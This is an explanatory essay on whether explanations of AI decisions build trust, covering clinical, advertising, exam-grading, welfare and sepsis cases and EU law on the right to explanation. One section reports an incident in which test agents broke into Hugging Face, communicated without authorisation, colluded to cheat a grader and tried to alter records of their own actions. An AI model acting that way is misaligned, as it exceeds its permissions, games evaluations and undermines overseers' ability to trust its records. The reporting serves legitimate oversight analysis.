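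The experts rated their trust in the network's suggestions at 7.3 out of 10 without explanations and 8.8 with them, slightly above the 8.4 they gave for confidence in their own unaided marking. Some used the explanations in ways that required expert knowledge and that a patient could hardly have managed. The explanations alerted one expert to leg movements they had missed, and another noticed that the network relied on very different data from what a human scorer would normally look at.

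It is less clear that explanations made the experts more accurate. Kraft and colleagues report that when experts used the network to check their work, explanations improved performance by about 30%. To calculate this, they divided the experts' score by the network's own score on the same recording. The scores run from 0 to 1 and reflect both missed arousals and false alarms.

| When the network helped | Explanations | Experts with the network | Network alone | Ratio |
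|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a check afterwards | No | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| As a check afterwards | Yes | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| From the start | No | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| From the start | Yes | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

Each row is a different patient, and all eight experts worked on the same patients. The network happened to do worse on the two patients for whom it gave explanations, which raises the ratio whether or not the explanations helped. With explanations, the experts' own score was about 13% higher when they used the network as a check and slightly lower when they had its help from the start.

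All these scores also depend on labels from the same source as the network's training labels. When the researchers instead scored participants against a consensus built mainly from their unaided marks, the network's help did not improve the scores. The experts agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, so it is hard to say which marks were right. With the network's help, they may mostly have learned to mark recordings the way its trainers did.

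Explanations also lengthened the typical session, from 38 to 66 minutes when experts checked their work afterwards and from 18 to 36 minutes when they had help from the start.

One expert trusted the network far too much. This expert said the network marked 95% of arousals correctly, and accepted most of its suggestions. With the network's help, the expert marked 311 events, of which 178 were not in the reference labels. Eight people are too few to show how common such overtrust is. They may also have been unusually friendly to AI, since many others had refused to take part, mainly because they feared losing their jobs to it or giving away their expertise.

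### Which differences between people matter

Level of experience may matter within a profession. Kraft and colleagues cite work by Gaube and colleagues, who found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experienced ones no significant benefit.

The evidence that every person needs a different explanation is weak. Sunny (2025) reports in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* that experts in a loan-approval game valued technical detail, while novices responded better to stories and examples. But the game had only 15 players, whom Sunny divided among four kinds of explanation, three age groups and three levels of familiarity with AI, so most combinations must have had one player or none.

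A larger study, *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), found little reason to personalise explanations. In it, 149 people reviewed online comments that an AI system had classified as toxic or not, with LIME highlighting the ten most important words in each. The researchers recorded people's age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits. Only age and the trait of openness were related to how well people actually understood the explanations, and none of the characteristics were related to how much they trusted the system.

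These results are compatible with the robot study. Everyone in the comment study had the same role and task, and the explanations were easy to judge. In one example, a swear word had a weight of 0.829 and no other word had more than 0.03, so any fluent English speaker could see what the system had responded to and whether that was sensible. Personality probably matters less than what people already know about the subject and what they need to use the explanation for. If so, a bank needs different explanations for applicants and loan officers, but doesn't need to tailor them to personality.

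### What people say they want

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, based its guidance on explaining AI decisions partly on citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence and discuss it before giving their views. The ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* lists five things that affect why people want an explanation and which kind they find useful.

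| Factor | What it covers | What the regulator suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The setting in which an organisation uses the system | Mortgage applicants will expect reasons that match established lending standards |
| Impact | How seriously the decision affects the person and society | For serious decisions, cover fairness, safety and consequences |
| Data | What kind of information the system uses, and whether the person can change it | Give reasons if a decision depends on spending habits; a patient with a genetic diagnosis may care more about what it means and whether it is reliable |
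| Urgency | How quickly someone must act on the decision | Start with the consequences and the system's safety |
| Audience | What the recipients already know, and any special needs | Use plain language, and tell people without expertise whom to contact |

By this account, people who ask for an explanation often want something other than an account of how a model reached its output. Someone facing an urgent medical decision may mainly want to know what happens next and whether the system is safe. Some people would rather have a doctor examine the reasons on their behalf. The ICO also advises organisations to make sure the most vulnerable recipients can understand what they are told, so an explanation that suits the average recipient may not be good enough.

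This kind of research shows what people hope to get from an explanation, but not whether they would use it well. In the sleep study, six of the eight experts preferred having the network's help from the start. Yet their counts of arousals, which doctors use in diagnosis, were closer to the reference when they worked alone first and checked afterwards. Differences between patients may explain some of this, and checking afterwards took about twice as long, so the preference was reasonable. One expert said that explanations made the work much faster, but when checking afterwards took about twice as long with them as without them. All eight said they completely understood the explanations. Kaur's data scientists were also confident, but they missed most of the problems.

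People's actions may also differ from what they say. According to Kraft and colleagues, Gaube and colleagues found that clinicians could express scepticism about an AI system's advice and still rely on it.

The wording of a survey question can affect the answers as much as people's opinions do. Most people would presumably say yes if asked whether they wanted an explanation, because they give up nothing by saying so. A harder question is whether they would prefer a more accurate system without explanations to a less accurate one with them, though Rudin disputes that people have to make this choice for decisions like loans.

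Even when people do have to choose between accuracy and explanations, the better choice depends on facts that most of them don't have. Suppose an unexplained system is right about 95% of applicants and an explained one about 90%. For every 1,000 applicants, the first makes 50 mistakes and the second 100. If the explanations let applicants get more than 50 of those 100 mistakes corrected, and nobody can correct the first system's mistakes, the second system leaves fewer mistakes uncorrected. Someone who chose accuracy in a survey might change their mind on learning this. A survey could establish whether people want explanations for their own sake, for instance as a matter of respect, but not which system would treat more of them correctly.

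### Trust in whoever stands behind a system

Most people board a plane without knowing how it works, because they trust the bodies that regulate airlines and certify pilots. In *Social Explainability of AI*, Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues tested whether information about oversight could similarly affect trust in AI. They first held four discussion sessions with 24 people, who wanted to know what data a system collected, how well it protected that data, how often it made mistakes, and who controlled and regulated it.

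The researchers then showed 350 people in the UK online advertisements, along with explanations of why each one had appeared. The technical explanation gave percentages, such as 30% for relevance to the person's offline activity and 20% for relevance to their search history. The social explanations said that the ICO had certified the system, that the company would not pass on the person's data, or that it would store the data for only 24 hours. Some social explanations also said that the person had searched for a related product. Participants rated two statements from 0 to 5: "I am confident in the system" and "I like using the system for decision making."

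Among people who rated their digital skills as excellent, the technical explanation produced the most trust. Among those who rated their skills as only satisfactory, the lowest group in the study, it produced the least trust of any combination of explanation and skill level. Trust in response to the social explanations varied much less with skill. Adding the line about earlier searches raised trust a little at every skill level, so even people with fewer skills seem to have wanted some reason for seeing the advertisement.

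These differences were small, and the average rating was only 2.32. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show that any of the explanations raised trust. Most worryingly, everyone saw the same ready-made advertisements, which had nothing to do with their own data. The percentages and past searches therefore didn't describe how the advertisements had reached participants, but they still affected trust.

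The Vienna residents who trusted a carbon calculator because researchers had made it were also judging the source, as were the data scientists who trusted SHAP because it was popular. Judging the source is often reasonable, since hardly anyone can check a model themselves and a competent regulator can check it for everybody. But the statement about certification did not include what the regulator had examined or when. A loan applicant who trusts her bank's model because of such a statement is right to do so only if the regulator examined the model and would have refused to certify a bad one.

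### One refusal, three explanations

One remedy is to design each explanation for a particular recipient and purpose. Data scientists already do this informally, and *Gamut*, a Microsoft study of how they interpret models, found that they often had to balance simplicity against completeness. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) propose first identifying who needs the explanation, then deciding what to explain and how to present it.

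The refused loan shows what this might involve. The network estimated the applicant's risk at 30%, and the bank's limit is 20%. (The new figures below are invented.) She needs to be able to understand the refusal, contest it or do better next time, so her letter might read:

> We lend if our system estimates that the chance of non-payment is below 20%. It estimated 30% for you. You would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, or with debts of £6,000 instead of £14,000. We took your debts from a credit report dated 3 March. If the figure is wrong, or if you would like a member of staff to review the decision, you can call this number.

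The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the estimate:

> Her estimated risk is 30%, compared with an average of 10%. Her income accounts for 12 points of the difference and her debts for 8. The debt figure is six weeks old. We have lent to few people with estimates above 20%, so this estimate is less certain than a low one.

The regulator wants to know how the bank treats applicants in general:

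> Last year the model refused 1,700 of 5,000 women and 1,400 of 5,000 men. Changing only the applicant's sex would have altered 27 of these 10,000 decisions. Letters to applicants mention only changes in income and debts. You may rerun the model on any application.

All three explanations could be true, but each would be a poor substitute for the others. The officer's version doesn't show the applicant what would have got her the loan, her letter doesn't show the officer how uncertain the estimate is, and neither would help the regulator find discrimination.

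The explanations could also seem to conflict. Suppose the applicant pays off £8,000 of debt because of her letter, then calls the bank and hears that her income counted against her more than her debts did. Both explanations are correct, because the letter describes a change that would have been enough to reverse the decision, while the one on the phone compares her with the average applicant. But she might reasonably suspect that somebody had lied to her. The bank could reduce this risk by producing all three versions from the same record and stating which question each one answers.

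A more serious danger is that a bank will use what it knows about recipients to persuade them. It could try several letters and keep the one that drew the fewest complaints. Complaints might fall because applicants understood their refusals better or because the letter discouraged them from objecting, and the bank would benefit either way. If the results of the advertising experiment also held for loans, a bank could win more trust from applicants with weak digital skills by mentioning a certificate than by giving the percentages, even if the percentages would have revealed a mistake.

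Atf and Lewis borrow two terms from Dwyer that fit this case. "Trust enforcement" means presenting selected information to make people trust a system, and "trust empowerment" means giving them all the relevant information so they can decide for themselves. A short letter has to be selective, however, so it matters whether the bank leaves information out because the applicant doesn't need it or because she could use it against the bank.

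Dhar and colleagues worry that people often receive just enough information to comply with a decision but not enough to challenge it, while developers and auditors get much fuller accounts. In their example, an imagined hospital uses a model to predict which heart patients will soon need to return. If its explanations are designed for the doctor, the patient may get none. They also warn that polished wording can make a serious decision harder to question. Their framework is a way to notice such choices, but because the hospital is imagined, the example is not evidence that tailored explanations work better.

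In a project at the London School of Economics, Powell worked with Flock, an insurer of drone flights, on ways to explain its prices. One prototype let customers look through other quotes for the same place and see how factors such as the weather changed the price. Customers could then check whether the company applied its rules consistently, instead of relying on one explanation the company had chosen. But Flock wanted to make transparency a selling point, and a bank may be less willing to reveal so much about its model.

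Powell also discussed with Google's designers whether groups of people could authorise a third party to see, on their behalf, when and how a system made decisions about their data, without seeing the data themselves. A consumer organisation might do this for loan applicants. It would need to see the officer's and regulator's versions as well as the applicants' letters, because the letters alone would not show what the bank had left out.

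## What happened when explained systems were put to use

A bank could write different explanations for an applicant, a loan officer and a regulator, but in practice it may write explanations only for its own engineers. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose organisations did not yet use explanation methods, and the other 30 or so described how their organisations used them.

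Bhatt and colleagues list eight selected uses of explanations, none of which involved explaining a decision to the person it was about. In five, the explanations went to machine learning engineers, mostly for finding faults in a model. In the other three, they went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators.

One company in the study helps lenders explain their credit models. Before a lender launches a model, its risk analysts look at the SHAP values to see whether the model relies on the same inputs as a human would. Customer support staff could also use the values to answer applicants' questions, but applicants did not see the explanations. The company had found that LIME's explanations often clashed with human intuition, though the cause may be the model rather than LIME.

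Other organisations wanted to explain decisions to the public but could not. An insurer hoped to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and tended to pick out the same few unusual drivers for everybody. Some organisations worried that explanations would reveal private data or details of the model. Others found that explanations often didn't match the judgement of their own experts, which they treated as the standard.

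These interviews are several years old. Most of the organisations that used explanations also belonged to the Partnership on AI, a group that promotes good practice, so they were probably keener to explain their models than most companies.

### Facebook's notices about advertisements

Facebook has explained its advertisements since 2014. A user can click "Why am I seeing this ad?" and read a short list of reasons. In *Investigating ad transparency mechanisms in social media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested these explanations by placing their own advertisements and comparing the reasons Facebook gave with the targeting they had requested. They found that the reasons were often incomplete and sometimes misleading.

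In one test, researchers targeted Facebook ads at people by email address. Members of the team wrote in Asia Times that Facebook's notices explaining the ads did not mention this. They also found that the notices revealed the most common characteristic an advertiser had chosen instead of the most distinctive one. Suppose a lender targets people who have looked for help with debts and who use a mobile phone. If 1% of users have looked for such help and 90% use a phone, the notice would mention the phone. This would be true, but the phone requirement excludes only one user in ten, while the debt requirement excludes 99 in 100. An advertiser could therefore add a common characteristic to hide a sensitive one.

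Some notices were wrong. Quartz reported that Facebook could give location as a possible reason when the researchers had not specified a location. Facebook replied that it reviews every advertisement before publication and aims to catch malicious advertisers then. Quartz also described evidence that users find very detailed reasons creepy and would rather be told that they are loyal to a brand than see a list of their purchases. That is a fair argument for tactful wording but not for false reasons, and the same users also wanted specific explanations.

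Andreou and colleagues could discover all of this because they controlled the advertisements. An ordinary user, like the man outside the nightclub in the bouncer problem, could not have discovered it from a single notice.

The early notices mostly repeated choices an advertiser had entered in a form, so Facebook could have made the notices complete. Giving a complete explanation became harder when its owner, Meta, started using machine learning to choose audiences. Advertisers no longer have to specify any interests, because the system finds likely customers from people's past behaviour and that of similar users.

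In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) collected 3,868 advertisements from 201 Facebook users after this change. Some were for things available only in one area, such as local events. For 67% of these, the notice gave only generic reasons, such as being over 18 and living in the United States. Those reasons apply to most American users, so they hardly explain why a particular person saw the advertisement. Castleman and Korolova suspect machine learning is responsible, but they could not tell which advertisements had used it.

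They also asked some participants to tell Facebook that they wanted to see less about parenting or weight control. This made no statistically significant difference, and the researchers call the setting ineffective. But each person contributed at most 22 advertisements, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Among people who used the setting for parenting, the share of related advertisements fell from 16% to 14%, while it rose from 13% to 19% among those who did not.

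Neither study measured whether the notices changed people's trust in Facebook, but they do show a difficulty that applies to deep learning. An honest company can copy rules set by a person into its explanation. If a network picks the audience, there is no such list of rules to copy, so the company has to use a post-hoc method and choose what to report. Since 2023, Meta has also listed some of the user's past activity, which it selects using further machine learning models.

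### England's examination grades

In England in 2020, people understood the main reasons for a decision quite well but rejected it. Schools had closed because of Covid-19 and the summer exams could not be held, so the regulator, Ofqual, had to award grades without them. Ofqual explains in its *Executive summary* (2020) that it asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have achieved. Teachers also ranked their students in each subject. According to Tes' *U-turn will mean A-level and GCSE teacher grades stand*, Ofqual's method then combined this ranking with the school's past results and the students' earlier attainment.

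A simplified example shows how this worked. Suppose that 10% of a school's past students got an A in chemistry and 30% got a B. This year's class has 20 students, so it gets two As and six Bs. The student whom her teacher ranked third gets a B, even if she is better than anyone the school has taught before. (The real method adjusted the number of each grade if the class had done unusually well or badly in earlier examinations, and relied on teachers' grades for small classes.)

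Ofqual could have given a student an accurate counterfactual explanation of her grade. She would have got an A if her teacher had ranked her one place higher, or if previous students at her school had done better. She could do nothing about either, and she might reasonably feel that other students' results should not have affected her grade.

Ofqual was less open than people sometimes remember. According to HEPI's *A-Levels 2020* (2020), MPs asked it to publish the details of its method immediately, and it refused. The chief regulator, Sally Collier, said that publishing them would let schools calculate the grades before results day. Ofqual had tested 12 approaches, and in July it revealed which one it would use. It set out the full method in a technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), which starts describing the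 core calculation on page 85. Most families probably learned about the method from the news.

Students received their A-level results on 13 August. About 39% of the results were at least one grade lower than the teachers' grades, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had promised that students could appeal using their mock exam results, but Ofqual published guidance on these appeals and quickly withdrew it. Within days, Williamson abandoned the calculated grades, apologised, and let the teachers' grades stand.

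People disagreed about what had gone wrong. In a statement to MPs, the chair of Ofqual argued that the problem was more fundamental than the algorithm's design, since Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had also withdrawn similar models. At a hearing, the chair of the Education Committee took Ofqual to mean that the algorithm was fair but people would not accept grades for exams they had not sat. Geoff Barton, the head of a school leaders' association, instead blamed "manifest injustices" in the statistical model.

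If Ofqual was right, people distrusted a method that deserved more trust, but if Barton was right, their distrust was warranted. Ofqual had an interest in the first view because it had designed the method. The withdrawals elsewhere are weaker evidence than they seem, because all four governments were under similar pressure in the same month and could see what the others were doing. The models may also have shared a fault, such as tying students to the past results of their schools.

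The grading system did not use deep learning, but a neural network trained on the same records could also have learned to rely on a school's past results. A faithful explanation would then have given students the same reason to object. A vaguer explanation might have led to fewer protests without making the grades any fairer.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to build a fair and open model, called Smart Check, to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists assessments of the tool's effects on privacy and human rights. The city also consulted stakeholders, including a council representing people affected by the system.

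The Digital Speaker's commentary *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* identifies the model as an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, none of them sensitive. Such a model uses a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. The data scientists in Kaur's study had found this broad kind of model easier to read than SHAP charts. Anyone with the curves can see exactly how an applicant got her score.

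In 2025, journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of Smart Check, which included *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025). According to the Pulitzer Center, the city responded to their public records request by giving them several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had assessed real applicants.

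According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city revised the model after testing revealed bias. It then tried the new version on live applications, but some bias remained, including against women, and the city scrapped the system. The Digital Speaker reports that the first version unfairly singled out migrants and men, and the later one singled out Dutch nationals and women. The register gives September 2023 as the end date.

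A model can be completely readable and still treat groups unequally. Suppose it flags everyone with an irregular income for investigation, and that 300 of every 1,000 honest women have one, compared with 200 of every 1,000 honest men. Each person flagged could be told, accurately, that their income is irregular. Honest women would be 50% more likely than honest men to be investigated, but that explanation doesn't show this, so someone has to count the decisions by group to see it.

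The same is true of a deep network, except that the city would also have had no curves to inspect. It would still have needed the count, even with a feature attribution for each applicant.

Amsterdam's openness helped people find out that its system did not deserve their trust. In that sense it worked better than an explanation that reassured everyone would have. The city had to be willing to measure the bias, publish its failure and stop, which many organisations would find harder than publishing a set of curves.

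### A deep learning system without explanations

Staff at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina came to use Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system that gave no reasons for its scores. It estimates which emergency patients will soon develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developers describe the project in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019).

The network updates each patient's risk of sepsis every hour using medical history, vital signs and test results. A specially trained nurse watches the scores on a tablet. If a patient's risk is high, the nurse calls the emergency doctor, who decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis.

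The developers decided not to explain individual scores. Doctors do not agree on a definition of sepsis or fully understand how it develops, and they already rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how the tests work. The developers tried to earn trust in other ways:

- They trained the model on the hospital's own records and tested it on later patients. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it ranked the right one higher about 94% of the time.
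- For three months before the launch, four clinical experts who had helped to design the system could use it while it had no effect on care.
- They presented cases to staff in which the model had succeeded and cases in which it had failed.
- They registered a clinical trial in advance, set targets, and discussed turning the system off if it missed them.
- Senior staff met every month to deal with complaints and change how people used the system.

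Staff also received a one-page sheet called "Model Facts", which the developers based partly on medicine labels. It described what the model was for, how well it had done in tests, where it had not been tested, and when to stop using it. It warned that the model gave no rationale for a high score. So Duke explained the system as a whole, but not its individual outputs.

For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the doctors, starting four months after the launch. Both groups felt they knew too little about machine learning to judge the model itself, so they judged it by their experience with it. The nurses generally thought it accurate. The doctors trusted it less because it missed some patients and raised false alarms about others.

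Only about one in five high-risk alerts was correct. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports an average of seven high-risk patients a day, so five or six of them would have been false alarms. That may be a good rate for catching a deadly condition early, but each call interrupted a busy doctor. The nurses had received data on the programme's success, while several doctors were still asking for feedback on the cases they had missed.

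Explanations might have helped the doctors. One of them had noticed that ordering blood cultures, which test for infection, seemed to prompt a call about an hour later. If that was right, the model's alerts partly reflected the doctors' own suspicions of infection. An accurate feature attribution could have confirmed this or ruled it out. The review *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* reports that in other hospitals too, some professionals cited a lack of transparency as a reason for distrusting such systems, though they also complained of false alarms and complexity.

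The nurses found a partial substitute that the developers had not planned. Before calling a doctor, they started reading the patient's full record so that they could answer questions about the case. The doctor therefore usually heard a nurse's reasons for considering sepsis, based on the patient's record, rather than an account of the network's calculation. Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions need explanations even if a model's outputs do not.

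This account comes mostly from people with a stake in the system. Sendak and colleagues built it, and Duke licensed the model to a company in 2019. Several of the same people took part in the interview study, and four of its 15 participants had helped design the system. However, an independently funded anthropologist observed the staff and interviewed people for the project. Sendak and colleagues also report some unflattering findings, including that staff may have trusted the model too much at first.

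### Why these cases cannot settle what causes trust

The cases differ in too many other ways to show that testing and good working relationships create trust while explanations do not. The people who ran Duke's system wanted doctors' opinions, and the doctors could ignore a score. Students in England had no such choice about their grades, and many had just lost a university place or feared they would. They might have protested just as much even if the grading system had gone through a year of careful testing.

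Duke introduced the network along with training, phone calls, monthly meetings and regular feedback, so any of these could have affected trust. Nobody knows whether trust would have been higher if the nurses had also seen explanations.

Before-and-after comparisons have a similar weakness. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports on a different system in two emergency departments. After the system was introduced, the in-hospital death rate from sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected. The system may well have saved lives, but other improvements in care over the same period could account for part of the difference. To isolate the effect of explanations, a hospital could show them on randomly chosen shifts for several months and compare how often staff accepted right and wrong alerts with and without them.

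The reported cases may also be unrepresentative, because journalists tend to investigate systems that fail and developers tend to write about those that succeed. A company that explained its decisions well and had no complaints might never appear in either kind of report.

Individual cases are more useful for refuting general claims than for proving them. Duke's nurses trusted Sepsis Watch without explanations of its individual outputs, so such explanations aren't necessary for all trust in deep learning systems. England dropped its calculated grades even though people could understand the reasons for them, so understanding the reasons for a decision is probably not enough to make people accept it.

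### Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident is a rare case in which both the builder and an outside group published accounts of the same event. OpenAI published its explanation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day.

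Goyal and colleagues used this investigation, which had to keep to questions agreed in advance, as an example of restricted access. But the access was generous in some ways. METR studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files they had exchanged, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a much fuller set, and METR substantially revised its report.

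According to both accounts, the trouble started while the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Some of its tasks were probably impossible. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate and began cooperating to cheat. OpenAI calculated that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that its models had never solved.

| Subject | OpenAI's account | METR's account |
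|---|---|---|
| Motive for the attack | Looking for solutions was a primary driver; many agents continued because they hoped to satisfy the grader | Mainly to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers |
| Concealment | Not one of the four patterns of misbehaviour it identifies | A main finding: agents studied how to alter records of their own actions, and about 7% of transcripts contained small successful attempts |
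| Causes in training | Cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during training | Outside the agreed scope |
| Warnings and safeguards | Staff saw early signs in May; monitoring did not cover these tests | Outside the agreed scope |

The difference over motive is partly one of emphasis. OpenAI also reports that most of the agents already had the answers and kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had got them. But the emphasis matters, because trying to deceive the grader, unlike ordinary cheating by looking up answers, suggests that an agent's own records may be unreliable.

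Both accounts of the motive depend heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which can leave out what influenced a model. The investigators could compare this reasoning with the agents' messages and actions, so it is better evidence than a single explanation from a language model. However, METR had far too much material to read and used GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the attacking agents had also run on, to analyse most of it. METR found errors in the analysis and could not rule out that the model had misled it.

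OpenAI admits in its account that staff noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, and that some early signs should have prompted a faster response. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week after it happened, and that its account leaves out the exact prompt it had given the agents. METR describes the instructions only in general terms, but reports that they clearly prohibited solving the tasks by other means.

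METR did not check the most reassuring parts of OpenAI's account. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and that the safeguards in its public products can make such behaviour over 100 times less likely. Both claims may be true, but they support OpenAI's case that it can prevent another incident, and METR had not seen the report before publication.

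METR was not fully independent either. It took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information and limited how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where its report notes otherwise. It also admits that a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about the text, but it stands by its conclusions.

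According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires interviewing staff, reading complete transcripts, running every model involved, and searching the training data for similar behaviour. METR had the interviews and most of the transcripts. It could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers, and it did not examine the training data. Outsiders could therefore confirm much of what the agents did, but the public has only OpenAI's explanation of how training had made them likely to do it.

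## What laws and courts require of an explanation

METR could see only what OpenAI agreed to show it, but a court can order a company to hand over information it would rather keep. Legal disputes therefore help show what an explanation has to do when its recipient has reason to doubt the company giving it, a situation that Bordt and colleagues call adversarial. Laws and rulings record what lawmakers and judges thought a company owed to someone it had refused, though they can't show whether explanations make people trust decisions.

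### The rights in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side, and contest the decision.

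Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask a company whether it makes such decisions about them and, if so, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision. It is part of the law's preamble, which helps judges interpret the articles but is not binding by itself, so legal scholars spent years arguing about whether the right existed.

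Courts also had to settle what counts as an automated decision. Suppose the bank buys its 30% risk estimate from a credit agency. The agency could say it only supplied a number, and the bank could say a loan officer made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

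### A refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile operator had refused a woman identified as CK a phone contract costing €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about how it had assessed her. The agency went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her anything more. It had already given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting".

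In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough. The ruling became final, but the agency told CK nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already complied. CK took the council to a court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list was:

- the personal data about CK that went into the score
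- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value, such as an age band

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether her score was consistent with them. This is similar to looking for incoherent pairs in the bouncer problem, where comparing people reveals inconsistencies that may not be visible in a single explanation.

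The information the agency had sent CK indicated that her credit standing was very good, but its actual assessment had classed her as a bad risk even for €10 a month. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether CK was entitled to verify what the agency told her, since the right to an explanation would be useless if companies could answer with incorrect information.

### What counts as meaningful information

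The CJEU started with the word "meaningful", which the official translations of the GDPR render differently. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian one uses a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish ones stress importance. The English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so accurate information does not qualify unless it is also useful and intelligible.

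The judges held that the information is mainly meant to let people use their rights under Article 22 to express a view and contest the decision, and that people cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for it. They concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result.

The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. It cannot just send a complex formula or describe every step in detail, because neither would be short and clear enough. It also cannot use the system's complexity as a reason not to explain. For a credit profile like CK's, the judges suggested that a national court might accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This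 is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

This is a legal answer to the objection that an explanation may explain nothing if it ignores who will receive it. The formula on the expert's list would have fully accounted for CK's score, but sending it to her would not have met the agency's duty. Sending the formula for the bank's network would fall even further short, because it contains millions of weights. The judges objected to *complex* formulas, however, so a bank that scored people by income minus twice their debts could perhaps send the formula itself.

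Under this ruling, the words "actually applied" would make it unlawful to explain a substitute model that played no part in the decision, as the dishonest provider does in the bouncer problem, though this would be no easier to detect. The ruling's implications for an honest post-hoc method such as LIME are less clear, because LIME describes the real model only approximately and the judges did not discuss how close an approximation has to be.

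They also did not discuss what a company should do when many counterfactuals are true. If a bank picked one that left out an applicant's sex, its letter might count as an explanation of how different data would have changed the result. But if the bank had used her sex, the letter would fail the requirement that she can understand which of her data it used.

### When a company claims a trade secret

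Austrian law had generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court must then weigh both sides' interests case by case and decide how much the person may see. Concern for secrecy should not lead to a refusal to tell the person anything.

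Under the ruling, therefore, CK should get an account she can understand, and someone with legal powers can see the material behind it. This answers the other objection, that a builder's explanation may not be objective. The agency no longer decides whether its own claim of secrecy is justified. A data protection authority can demand any information it needs for its work, and its staff must keep what they learn confidential. A court can also appoint an expert to read a formula that would mean nothing to CK.

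The Vienna court had asked whether an authority or court should also check independently that the company's information was true. The CJEU's answer is incomplete. It described a weighing of interests and required the agency to explain why the favourable result it had sent CK differed from its actual assessment, but it did not say how anyone should verify the new explanation. A judge who receives a formula still has to establish that the company used it on CK. An expert could test the formula on past decisions, and a cryptographic commitment made before the decision could settle the question.

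The European Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Who owes an explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include AI used in credit assessment, as National Law Review notes. The act distinguishes the provider, usually the system's builder, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

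| Rule | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The company responsible for the personal data | The person the decision is about | An explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied |
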